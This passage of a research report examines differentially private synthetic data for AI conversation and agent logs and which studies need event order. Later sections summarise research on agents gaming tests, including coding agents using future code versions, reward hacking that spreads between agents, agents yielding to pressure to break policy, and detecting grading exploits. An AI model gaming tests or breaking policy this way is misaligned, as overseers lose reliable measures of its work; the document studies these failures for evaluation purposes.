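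The correlation was 0.36 for valid timestamps, 0.46 for changes within each history and 0.53 for structure, such as the length of histories. For timestamps, the order of 36% of generator pairs was reversed. A dataset of daily store sales, in which every store has one record per day, shows why. A perfect score for unique dates is therefore 1, but the generator ClavaDDPM scored only 0.63, despite scoring 0.85 on ordinary fidelity.

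Kwon and colleagues then tested which kind of fidelity better predicted success on real tasks. These are the correlations for models that used past records as well as current ones:

| Dataset | Ordinary fidelity | Fidelity within histories |
|---|---|---|
| Rossmann (store sales) | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Walmart (store sales) | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Fannie Mae (home loans) | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| Freddie Mac (home loans) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
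| Average | 0.40 | 0.68 |

On average, fidelity within histories was the better guide, but ordinary fidelity did better on one dataset and equally well on another. In a second test, the average correlation was 0.40 for fidelity within histories and 0.17 for ordinary fidelity, and the whole difference came from the Walmart dataset. Each correlation was calculated from only seven or eight generators. The results are good evidence that ordinary fidelity is unreliable, but they don't show that measuring fidelity within histories can replace a test on the task.

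The two generators that were best at producing valid dates for the store sales also reproduced the most three-record sequences from the real data. Their exposure scores were 0.82 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other six scored 0.17 or less. Both had looked fairly safe on measures that compared single records, so a privacy test for logs should also check for copied sequences.

### Agreeing on the criteria first

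In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published differentially private synthetic records of 165,915 births from 2014. Hod and Canetti had agreed in advance with the ministry's experts on eight criteria that the release had to meet (*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, 2024).

| Largest permitted error | Limit | Published result | ε for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
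| Any frequency table, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% | 0.01 |
| Any single-column count, as a ratio | 1.4 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| Mother's average number of births, by group | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average birth weight, by group | 100 g | 28.6 g | 0.17 |
| Average week of pregnancy, by group | 1 week | 0.06 weeks | 0.02 |
| Regression coefficients | 30 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Regression predictions | 5 g | 0.35 g | 0.04 |
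| Records without a similar real counterpart | 5% | 3.9% | 0.01 |

The last criterion required matching synthetic and real births one-to-one. The ministry's experts had at first rejected synthetic data because people might regard it as fake, and this test eased their concern.

Each test compares the release with real births, so its result reveals a little about them. Hod and Canetti therefore added noise to every result, which is why one error in the table is negative. The eight tests used ε = 0.99 and fitting the generator used ε = 4. They generated candidates until one passed all eight tests. Normally every failed attempt would add to the total privacy loss, but they published only the successful candidate, so a theorem by Liu and Talwar limits the loss from the whole search to twice that of one attempt. The total ε was 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98.

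Noise can also make a bad release pass. The experts would have accepted a ratio of 2 on the second criterion, but Hod and Canetti lowered the limit to 1.4 so that a release with a ratio of 2 or more would pass at most about 5% of the time.

The search would never end if no configuration of the generator could meet the criteria, so they first tested configurations on public records of US births and kept only those with at least a 10% chance of passing. This testing can't simply be done on the private data because, as Hay and colleagues explain, choosing the algorithm that performs best there would itself leak information.

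*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) judges the release useful enough for the queries chosen beforehand. According to the release's documentation, nothing guarantees accuracy for other uses, such as complex machine learning or anomaly detection. The dataset was also simple, with six columns and one row per birth. Hod and Canetti later found that they had added only half the required noise to one test, so they counted its ε as 0.04 instead of 0.02.

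### A procedure for AI logs

Suppose a developer wants outsiders to use the first 50 steps of a coding agent's run to predict whether the run will succeed. The developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Name the task.** Before fitting anything, write down the prediction, the score and the lowest result that would still be useful. Then check that the generator records every field the task needs. This step alone would have caught the missing answers in the knowledge-tracing data.

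2. **Find the ceiling and the floor.** The ceiling is the score of a model trained on real runs. For the floor, try always predicting the most common outcome, shuffling the outcomes between runs, and having a language model invent runs from the field names. Shuffle the steps within each run as well, to see whether the task depends on order. If the ceiling and the highest floor are close together, choose another task.

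3. **Rehearse on public or simulated runs.** Run the generator without noise, then at several values of ε, with several random seeds each. If the noise-free version fails, change the design. If only the noisy versions fail, use more data, ask for less detail or accept a larger ε.

4. **Check the rules that are already known.** Timestamps should not run backwards, and a tool's result should follow the call that produced it. These checks need no private data, so they don't use any of the privacy budget.

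5. **Budget for the final test.** This can be cheap. Suppose the privacy unit is a user and the developer keeps 10,000 users out of the fitting. If the score is the average of each user's accuracy, replacing one user changes it by at most 1/10,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise on the score is then within 0.003 of zero 95% of the time. Each user's data enters either the fitting or the test, so the two budgets don't add up. Retention is harder to publish, because one user could have a large and unpredictable effect on the model trained on real data. It is simpler to fix a pass mark after the rehearsal and compare the noisy score with that. A developer who keeps generating candidates until one passes also has to account for the search, as Hod and Canetti did.

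6. **Publish the results with the data.** Include the pass mark, the noisy score, the size of the noise and the tasks that failed in rehearsal. Researchers with a different question can then see that nobody has tested the release for it.

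## Do private generators work on conversations and tool-use text?

Private generators can write conversations and tool requests that are useful for training other models, but there is little evidence yet that they preserve how a conversation or an agent's run develops over several turns. Much of the text's fluency, and some of its plausible order, comes from the public language model that writes it.

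### Three ways to generate private text

The most direct way to generate differentially private text is to fine-tune a language model on the private text with DP-SGD, as PATH does for tables, and then sample from it. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this produces the best text when there are enough records and computing power. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which AI developers have for their own models but most other organisations don't.

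*Private Evolution* avoids training altogether:

1. A public model writes a batch of candidate texts from a general prompt.
2. Much as in PATH's selection step, each private text votes for the candidate with the most similar embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's content.
3. The software adds noise to the vote totals and draws candidates at random, favouring those with more votes.
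4. The public model writes variations on the chosen candidates, and the process repeats.

The private text never enters the model that writes the synthetic text, and it affects the output only through the noisy votes. To protect all of a user's texts together, the developer can scale down the votes of anyone who contributed several.

The votes carry limited information. If 10,000 conversations vote on 2,000 candidates, each candidate gets five votes on average. Over ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ of about one in 100,000, the noise added to each candidate's total has a standard deviation of about 12 votes. To stand out from the noise, a candidate has to be the closest match for dozens of conversations, so a behaviour that occurs in only ten will probably disappear.

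*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It trains the writing model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to get a higher reward. The reward for a synthetic text $d$ is its average similarity to the $n$ private texts, plus noise. A second language model checks whether the text follows its prompt, and the reward is zero if it doesn't. Without this check, the writing model can get a high reward for less useful text.

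If similarity means the cosine between two embeddings, each scaled to length one, the reward before noise is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle e(d),e(x_i)\rangle=\Big\langle e(d),\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e(x_i)\Big\rangle ,$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of private text $x_i$. Apart from a cap on very high similarities, this reward therefore depends only on the average of the private embeddings. Two very different logs with the same average would train the model in the same way. For conversations, Xu and colleagues added two terms to the reward, which compare the number of words in each turn and the overlap in vocabulary.

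### Training a model on synthetic chats

Xu and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that they treated as private. The privacy guarantee covered one conversation at a time. A small public model, Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters, wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations. They then trained GPT-2 on these and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in real conversations.

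| What GPT-2 trained on | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, using DP-SGD | 47.1% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| DP-RFT conversations | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| Private Evolution conversations | 43.5% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen's conversations, no private data | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |

The first row shows the result of training GPT-2 directly on 2,000 private conversations. This is not a synthetic release, because researchers get a model but no conversations to read. Sampling from a privately fine-tuned generator could give a different score.

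Both synthetic methods clearly gained from the private data, since they scored at least nine points above Qwen alone. DP-RFT's lead over Private Evolution is less certain. It was 1.6 points at ε = 1, while Private Evolution's scores varied by 1.3 points across privacy settings and were lowest with no noise. With a smaller downstream model, BERT-small, the lead at ε = 1 was only 0.3 points. Both methods did much better with BERT-small than DP-SGD did on the same number of real conversations. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to BERT-small being pretrained for a different kind of prediction.

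Predicting the next token does not require more than one turn. The score averages over every token, and the best clues to the next token are usually the words just before it in the same message. GPT-2 can also read only 1,024 tokens at a time, while the average WildChat conversation has about 2,800. A release with its turns in the wrong order might therefore score almost as well as one with them in the right order. Xu and colleagues also compared turn lengths. DP-RFT matched the overall distribution better, but Private Evolution better reproduced the mixture of short user messages and long replies.

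DP-RFT also produced conversations that were too typical. Their average similarity to the private log was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for real conversations. But on a measure of the distance between whole collections, DP-RFT scored 0.71 at ε = 1, compared with 0.38 for Private Evolution and 0.07 for real conversations. One would expect a reward based on an average to have this effect.

The topics of the synthetic conversations came largely from outside the log. Each conversation started from a prompt that specified a topic, a task and a tone, such as health research in an inquisitive tone. The researchers built these prompts from public knowledge and gave zero reward to conversations that strayed too far from them. Topic counts from such a release would therefore mostly reflect the prompts.

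### Does the form of a conversation survive?

*Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic text follows the formal rules of the original. It used 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, another collection of chats with an AI system. A synthetic conversation is valid if its messages are labelled and alternate between the human and the AI. The private generators in this table had ε = 4.

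| Generator | Valid form | Coverage of real conversations | Accuracy on a labelling task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, prompt only | 3% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, private fine-tuning | 0% | 0 | none |
| GPT-2, private fine-tuning with instructions | 55% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2, Private Evolution | 57% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 87% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, Private Evolution | 86% | 0.15 | 0.39 |

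Coverage is roughly the share of real conversations that have a close synthetic counterpart. For the labelling task, a model trained on the synthetic conversations had to predict the labels GPT-4o assigned to real ones.

Private data raised GPT-2's share of valid conversations from 3% to more than half. It didn't help GPT-4o, which could already write conversations in the right form, and Private Evolution reduced GPT-4o's coverage. On the labelling task, conversations that GPT-4o wrote without private data were as useful as the private releases, so success on this task is almost no evidence of what a release has preserved from the log.

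The generators mostly failed on more complicated structures. Wang and colleagues also tested them on peer reviews of research papers, in which several reviewers comment, authors respond and the discussion branches. No generator produced more than 19% valid output. The stated privacy guarantees are also unclear, because the paper gives δ = 0, which the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD can't achieve.

A conversation counts as valid if the speakers alternate, even if the user ignores every reply and the turns make no sense together. Struct-Bench also checks whether replies are as closely related to their questions as in the real data, but GPT-4o did about as well on this without private data as with it. This check covers only pairs of messages, so it would not detect a user returning to an earlier problem after six turns.

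Wang and colleagues raised the share of valid conversations to as much as 94% by having the language model Llama 3 8B repair the format and by changing how Private Evolution writes variations. The repairs can change who said what. In one example, part of the reply ended up in the user's message. In the revised method, Private Evolution varies only the user's questions, and the public model writes all the replies. This improved quality and coverage scores, but the replies are Llama's, so they don't show researchers how the original chatbot answered.

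### Sharing how people use tools

An agent with access to thousands of tools has to find the few that suit each request. *SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) proposes a way for organisations to pool what they have learned about this task without sharing users' requests. The organisations release a noisy count of how often people used each tool and a small language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The model reads a tool's public documentation and writes requests that the tool might serve, and the counts determine how many it writes for each tool. A search index then matches new requests against these artificial ones.

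The guarantee covers one record, meaning one request and the tools that served it. Someone who sent many requests gets weaker protection.

Chakraborty and Gupta tested this with 2,159 real tools and 4,306 usage records. The table shows how often the index placed a correct tool in its top five at ε = 4. Jina and Nomic are embedding models that do the matching.

| What the index uses besides documentation | Used tools, Jina | Used tools, Nomic | Unused tools, Jina | Unused tools, Nomic |
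|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.5% | 50.1% | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| Public model's requests, equal numbers per tool | 41.2% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 65.5% |
| Public model's requests, private counts | 47.2% | 56.4% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| SYNAPSE | 57.4% | 60.2% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Public model's requests, counts also added to the score | 65.2% | 70.9% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Real requests, no privacy | 58.9% | 57.9% | 49.0% | 69.7% |

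Comparing the third and fourth rows gives the best evidence that private training made the text more useful. Both rows use the same counts and base model, but private training added ten points with Jina and four with Nomic for tools that people had used. On a second catalogue, SYNAPSE's gain over documentation alone was only three to four points.

The method in the fifth row uses only the private counts and a public model's text, yet it beats SYNAPSE on used tools by a wide margin. It does this by favouring popular tools, which makes unused ones much harder to find. Chakraborty and Gupta ran this comparison after seeing the test results, and they label it as post hoc.

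They also acknowledge other limits. Language models wrote the requests in both catalogues, so the experiments can't show the value of real users' requests. The five "organisations" are random parts of one dataset. The noise came from public random seeds, so anyone could subtract it from the counts, and the test releases have no privacy guarantee. In a real deployment, at least three of the five organisations would have to be honest, and tuning the settings on a separate release from the same records would double the privacy budget.

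The noise also produced artificial requests for tools that nobody had used. Of these 1,602 tools, about 260 received requests with the Jina settings and about 700 with the Nomic settings. This may do little harm in a search index, but it would mislead research on tool use, because a usage log would record use that never happened. The experiment also covered only the first question in each conversation and the tools that suited it. It left out the order in which the agent called the tools, so it can't show whether a private generator preserves an agent's run.

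### Synthetic preferences that beat the real ones

Developers train chatbots on preference records, each of which contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes DPPrefSyn, a method that learns from people's choices without copying their text.

The method first computes the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers and compresses it to 20 numbers. It sorts these differences into five clusters and uses DP-SGD to learn 20 weights for each cluster, which describe what people in that cluster tend to prefer. A public model then writes five answers to each of many public prompts. The method uses the weights to pick the best and worst answers to each prompt, and each pair becomes a synthetic preference record. The prompts and answers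 contain no private text.

Gao and Yang trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, on the results. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often Pythia's answers were better than the preferred answers in the real test data.

| Dataset | Real records, no privacy | Real records, ε = 2 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (questions and answers) | 8.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| Anthropic-HH (helpful and harmless answers) | 38.7% | 37.0% | 56.5% |
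| TL;DR (summaries) | 64.5% | 62.0% | 68.5% |

Private synthetic records outperformed real records used without privacy protection, largely because the public model wrote better answers than those in the real records. The noise added for privacy can't have provided more information about what people prefer.

Pythia was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate the preferred answers. On Anthropic-HH, it reached 55.2% by imitating the public model's answers and 32.0% by imitating the real preferred answers. The second stage, which uses the comparisons between answers, added 1.3 points for the synthetic records and 6.7 points for the real ones. Gao and Yang suggest that the model trained on synthetic records had less room to improve. This is plausible, but it also means that most of its advantage was there before Pythia learned from any comparison.

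Changing the public model could reverse the result. In a test on OpenAssistant at ε = 4, Gao and Yang trained a different model, Qwen 3 4B. It scored 86.5% when an instruction-tuned version of Qwen wrote the answers, 51.7% when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 54.9% when it was trained privately on the real records. All three cases used the same private records and privacy budget.

Gao and Yang argue that better answers don't explain all of DPPrefSyn's gain. When they gave the comparison method answers from the same public model, its score on OpenAssistant rose from 6.1% to 9.5%, which closed about 60% of the gap to DPPrefSyn's 11.9%. The rest could come from DPPrefSyn making better use of people's preferences, or from the comparison method adding noise while training the whole chatbot, which DPPrefSyn doesn't do. A more telling control would keep the same prompts and answers but choose the preferred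 answer at random or with a public model of what people like. Any advantage DPPrefSyn had over that control would have to come from the private choices.

The privacy proof also seems to have a small gap. The published algorithm uses the exact number of records in each cluster, but the proof omits this use of private data. Adding noise to the five counts would have very little downside.

### Good training text and real behaviour

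A developer training a chatbot needs good examples and may not care where they came from, but a researcher studying what users or agents did needs a release whose patterns come from the real log. Suppose people in a synthetic log often ask a follow-up question to check medical advice. The researcher can't tell from the text alone whether real users did this or the pattern came from the public model's training data.

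The choice of public model can matter more than the privacy setting. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) ran Private Evolution without privacy noise on the same Reddit posts using four different models. A model trained on GPT-3.5's output predicted 31.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 19.9% for one trained on GPT-4o mini's output. By contrast, in Xu and colleagues' test on WildChat, going from no noise to ε = 1 changed the scores of both synthetic methods by about a point or less.

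Training on private data does change what these models write. GPT-2 learned to alternate between speakers, Qwen's conversations became closer to real ones, and SYNAPSE's requests were more useful than those of an untrained model. But these changes concern format, wording and single requests. PATH provides better evidence on order, but only for short tables. Different tests would be needed to show that a release preserves order across many turns.

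A first test is to have the same public model write conversations from the same prompts without any private data, then look for behaviour that differs from the real log. Suppose 12% of real users rephrase a request after the chatbot refuses it, but 40% do so in the public model's version. If the figure in the private release is 33%, the release has closed a quarter of the gap between the public model's version and the real log. Researchers could repeat this for patterns that span two, five or ten turns. The comparison becomes more important as public models improve, because a better model writes more convincing conversations without seeing the log.

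A planted pattern would give stronger evidence. A researcher could make two versions of a public chat log in which half of the users mention a deadline in their first message. In one version, only the users with a deadline ask for a shorter answer in their fifth message, and in the other, only the users without a deadline do. Both versions then have the same share of users who mention a deadline and the same share who ask for a shorter answer. If private generators fitted to the two versions each reproduce the right pattern, the connection must have come from the log, because both used the same public model.

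A developer can check Private Evolution and DP-RFT with even less work, because both compare private and synthetic conversations mainly through embeddings. The developer can embed some public conversations, shuffle the turns within each one and embed them again. If the embeddings barely change, Private Evolution's votes and DP-RFT's rewards can't favour the correct order, and any sensible order in the output came from the public model.

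## Which studies of AI logs depend on the order of events?

Studies that count topics or errors can often work from frequency tables. Researchers usually need whole runs with the steps in order, and often the exact text, to find out why an agent failed, whether it cheated or how a conversation developed. When several agents work together, researchers also need to know which agent saw whose work.

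### What researchers look for

Evaluators use logs to study what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and whether a test worked properly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signals in a single message, in a whole transcript and across many transcripts. Researchers can see from one tool call that a tool timed out, but they have to read the whole transcript to notice that an agent contradicted itself.

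In a worked example by Dubois and colleagues, a model did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity challenges, and in some transcripts it refused to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some clear refusals. They then had a language model classify entire transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A run that starts with a refusal and ends with a solution can contain as many refusals as one that starts well and then fails because the agent refuses to continue.

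Other studies need much less detail. *Working with AI* (2025) used Bing Copilot conversations to study how generative AI may affect different occupations, and reported only highly aggregated figures. Marginals can support such results if someone has first sorted the conversations into the right categories.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

Most tests of AI agents report only whether the agent passed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that these scores can mislead in three ways:

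- **They can misstate ability.** Some coding agents found later versions of the code in a project's history, which gave them a way around fixing the bug themselves. In the other direction, a scoring bug in one benchmark led evaluators to underestimate a model's performance by 16%.
- **They can fail to predict usefulness.** Maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a popular coding test.
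- **They can hide harm.** An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the code.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should build better tests, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

They divide a transcript into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including instructions, tools and constraints. The execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls, results and errors. The outputs are the final submission and its grading, including the rubric and decision.

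One of their principles is that the log must not leave out significant parts of the agent's trajectory, though not every study needs all of it. Researchers looking for signs of skill may need only the execution. To decide whether an agent cheated, they also need its full instructions, because the same action can be allowed in one task and forbidden in another.

### Half of the tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to τ-Bench Airline, a test with 50 customer service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual score, pass∧5, estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of five attempts at a task:

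$$\text{pass}\wedge 5=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{5}\Big/\binom{n_i}{5},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ the number of attempts at task $i$ and $c_i$ the number that succeeded.

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They then gave two language models the prompt, log, agent's submission and answer key for failed runs, and asked whether the test was at fault. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

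They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass∧5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Given these averages, agents must have scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The search began with tasks that agents rarely passed, so removing the faulty ones was almost certain to raise the average. The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the manual check, and an Amazon team had earlier judged 41 of the 50 to be faulty too.

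Kirgis and colleagues also studied 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Could synthetic transcripts have shown this?

The customers in τ-Bench are simulated, so there is little personal information to protect. τ-Bench is still a useful test of what researchers could learn from a similar log of real customers.

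A private release could probably have provided the first clue. Suppose each of the 13 models attempted every task five times, and the privacy guarantee covers one run. Each task then has 65 runs, and a success rate of 5% means about three successes. At ε = 1, the noise changes each count by no more than 3 in either direction 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish tasks that almost every agent fails from tasks that many agents pass. Comparing individual models on each task would be much harder, because each count would cover only five runs.

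The synthetic log would also have to preserve the relation between tasks and outcomes. If an agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass∧5 is 50%. A generator that measures tasks and outcomes separately would keep the overall success rate correct but give every task a success rate of about 50%, so pass∧5 would fall to about 3%.

The faults themselves would be very hard to find. In one task, a date of birth in the answer key did not match the one in the database. In another, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. A generator that writes new dates and prices could remove these contradictions or create others. A researcher who found a mismatch in a synthetic transcript would not know whether it came from the benchmark or the generator.

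The persuasion result depends on the order of events, because it requires the agent to have broken the policy after the customer applied pressure. Adjacent turns could show a plea followed by a refund, but whether that refund broke the rules may depend on the ticket type, which the agent looked up several turns earlier. A generator that lost this connection could turn a legitimate refund into a violation, or hide a real violation.

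### Requests that build up over several turns

People often spread a request to a chatbot over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives a made-up example in which someone asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds a budget and the need for Linux support. The third message rejects a suggestion and asks which option is better, so someone who read only that message would not know that the user wants a laptop.

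Tannenbaum studied 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research collection. All were in English and had at least two user messages. Tannenbaum used fixed rules to search them for nine types of detail, such as a budget, a location, a correction or a request for evidence.

| Finding | Commercial | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier message has a type of detail that the last one lacks | 50.3% | 44.8% |
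| The last message adds a new type of detail | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| The last message has every type found in the conversation | 26.1% | 26.2% |

The final row covers only conversations in which the rules found at least one type of detail. Longer conversations more often had a type of detail that appeared only before the last message. Among those with five or more user messages, over 70% did in both collections.

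A synthetic dataset of separate prompts would lose these connections even if each prompt were realistic. Keeping only the first message, as Chakraborty and Gupta did in their tool-use experiment, would not solve the problem. Among Tannenbaum's conversations with at least five user messages, fewer than one in six had a first message that included every type found in the whole conversation.

Tannenbaum's main counts depend on order only to identify the last message in each conversation. A researcher could shuffle the earlier messages within each conversation without changing any figure in the table. Interpreting a correction requires more information about order, because "not that one" makes sense only after the suggestion it rejects.

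The rules search for explicit wording, so they can miss or misidentify details. An earlier detail may also no longer apply by the last message. Tannenbaum did not rerun any prompts, so the study shows that single prompts omit information, but not how much that information would change the chatbot's answers.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people, including how chatbots responded to users in crisis. Researchers can study those responses in neighbouring messages, but a worsening delusion may develop across many conversations. A privacy guarantee for each user would also have to hide whether any one of the 19 people was included. Nine of their logs included discussions of AI sentience, and at ε = 1 a differentially private count of those logs could easily be anywhere from 6 to 12.

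### Finding the mistake or the shortcut

Developers want to know which step caused a failure so that they can repair the agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a run with hundreds of steps may fail because of a single early decision.

*DeFA* (2026), a method for finding that step, traces how errors affect later steps. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, which leads to a wrong answer at step 19. A language model picks step 16 as the cause after assessing, for each possible step, whether the agent could have acted correctly and whether doing so would have turned the failure into a success.

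A generator that preserved only neighbouring steps could easily separate the table from the comparison. Keeping every step in order would still not be enough, because a researcher has to check the comparison against the numbers in the table. If the generator invented those numbers, it might also have introduced the error at step 16.

Detecting a shortcut can require evidence from outside the agent's run. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the agent's trajectory and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had exploited the grading. The model was right 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the exploits and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

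*BenchShield* attributes this to a lack of evidence in the trajectory. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model with no useful evidence should be right about half the time. The lower score suggests that this model may also have relied on the wrong signs of cheating. To settle the true labels, the researchers also used the grader's source code, a record of how the outcome reached the score, and the test configuration. A synthetic release of agent trajectories would normally contain none of these.

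One study can need several kinds of structure. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs and started 79 sub-agents. A frequency table could show that only two of the outputs mainly involved forming hypotheses. Adjacent steps could show that the agent alternated between drafting and reviewing its paper. Only the whole run could show that it began with a long period of setting up tools and permissions.

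Pilditch and colleagues also matched files that agents read with earlier changes by other agents. They found 922 such connections across 131 separately logged sessions, including 346 between sub-agents. A connection shows that an agent opened a file, but not that it used the contents. Separate synthetic runs would not preserve even these connections, because a file in one run would have no real counterpart in another.

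### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

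In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. These results come from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
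| A cheat after review by another AI, almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A generator that paraphrased the instructions could remove the sentence that prompted the cheating.

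In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Differences between problems might explain some of this gap. All the agents in a network worked on the same problem, and on one problem none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. If a problem makes cheating more likely, an agent working on it is more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours that cheat. The experiments that changed only what an agent saw are therefore stronger evidence that cheating spreads.

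A synthetic release could preserve part of this result without linking any logs. When an agent opens the shared record, its teammates' code appears in the agent's own log, so a researcher can tell from that log whether the agent saw an accepted cheat and then cheated. The generator would have to keep these events in order, because an agent that opened the record after submitting its code could not have copied from it.

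Tracing how cheating spreads through a network requires links between logs. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. A table of cheating by round could show that rise but not its cause. Agents might have copied their neighbours, or they might have cheated after seeing honest code fail. Vaid also found some evidence for the second explanation. When six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

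A generator would have to treat an entire network as one record to preserve the links. Vaid's experiment had 12 networks, while private fine-tuning for text typically needs tens of thousands of records. Generating each agent separately would provide more records, but an agent's cheating in the synthetic data would then be unrelated to what its neighbours did.

The findings also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

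Even a perfect copy of a log could not replace the experiments that changed one label, because Vaid had to run the agents again to see the label's effect. Outside researchers who want to test causes therefore need access to the system or to records from someone else's experiment.

### The structure each study needs

The table lists the least structure that would usually be enough for each type of study. "Inference" marks a judgement based on how the study works, not on a test with private synthetic AI logs.

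| Type of study | Structure needed | Evidence from private synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | Marginals | Partly tested, on counts of tool use |
| Error rates | Marginals that include the tool or task | Inference |
| Conversation dynamics | Adjacent steps for replies; whole runs for requests that build up | Partly tested, on speaker order and pairs of messages |
| Detection of shortcuts | Whole runs, exact text and grading records | Inference |
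| Fault diagnosis | Whole runs and exact text | Inference |
| Spread of behaviour between agents | Links between runs, with events in order | Inference |

The tests on conversations cover only a small part of what researchers would want to study. Wang and colleagues checked whether speakers alternated and whether questions matched their replies, but deliberately left out relations among more than two messages. Xu and colleagues compared the lengths of turns and the overlap in their vocabulary. Neither test could show whether a budget the user gave in the first message still affected the fifth message.

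The best result for adjacent steps comes from Meng and colleagues' study of educational clickstreams, not from AI logs. It is weak evidence because data without the order of events scored even higher.

A developer can reduce the structure a study needs by first having a language model label each real run, for example as a refusal or a cheat. A marginal is then enough to publish the rate of each label.

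Outsiders who had only the labels could not check them against the runs. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues judged sound, and it missed two of the 25 faulty ones. The researchers could correct these mistakes because they had the transcripts. If the developer had published only GPT-5's labels, outside researchers would have concluded that 70% of the benchmark was faulty, while the manual check found 50%.

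## What would the guarantee hide, and what would it leave exposed, in evaluation and training logs?

Differential privacy hides whatever occurs in only a few units but can expose whatever occurs in many. For evaluation and training logs, people often want the opposite. A single run in which an agent deletes a company's database may be the most important thing in the log, yet any release with a strong guarantee has to conceal it. If the answer to a test question appears in hundreds of runs, an accurate generator will reproduce it.

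### The limit on finding a rare incident

Suppose an incident occurs in the data of $k$ units. A researcher applies a test to the synthetic release, which either raises an alarm or does not. The test could be a keyword search, a trained classifier or a person reading every record. Let $f$ be its false-alarm rate, meaning the probability of an alarm on a release made from the same log without those $k$ units. If each unit has a guarantee of ε with δ = 0, then

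$$\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{incident}]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}f .$$

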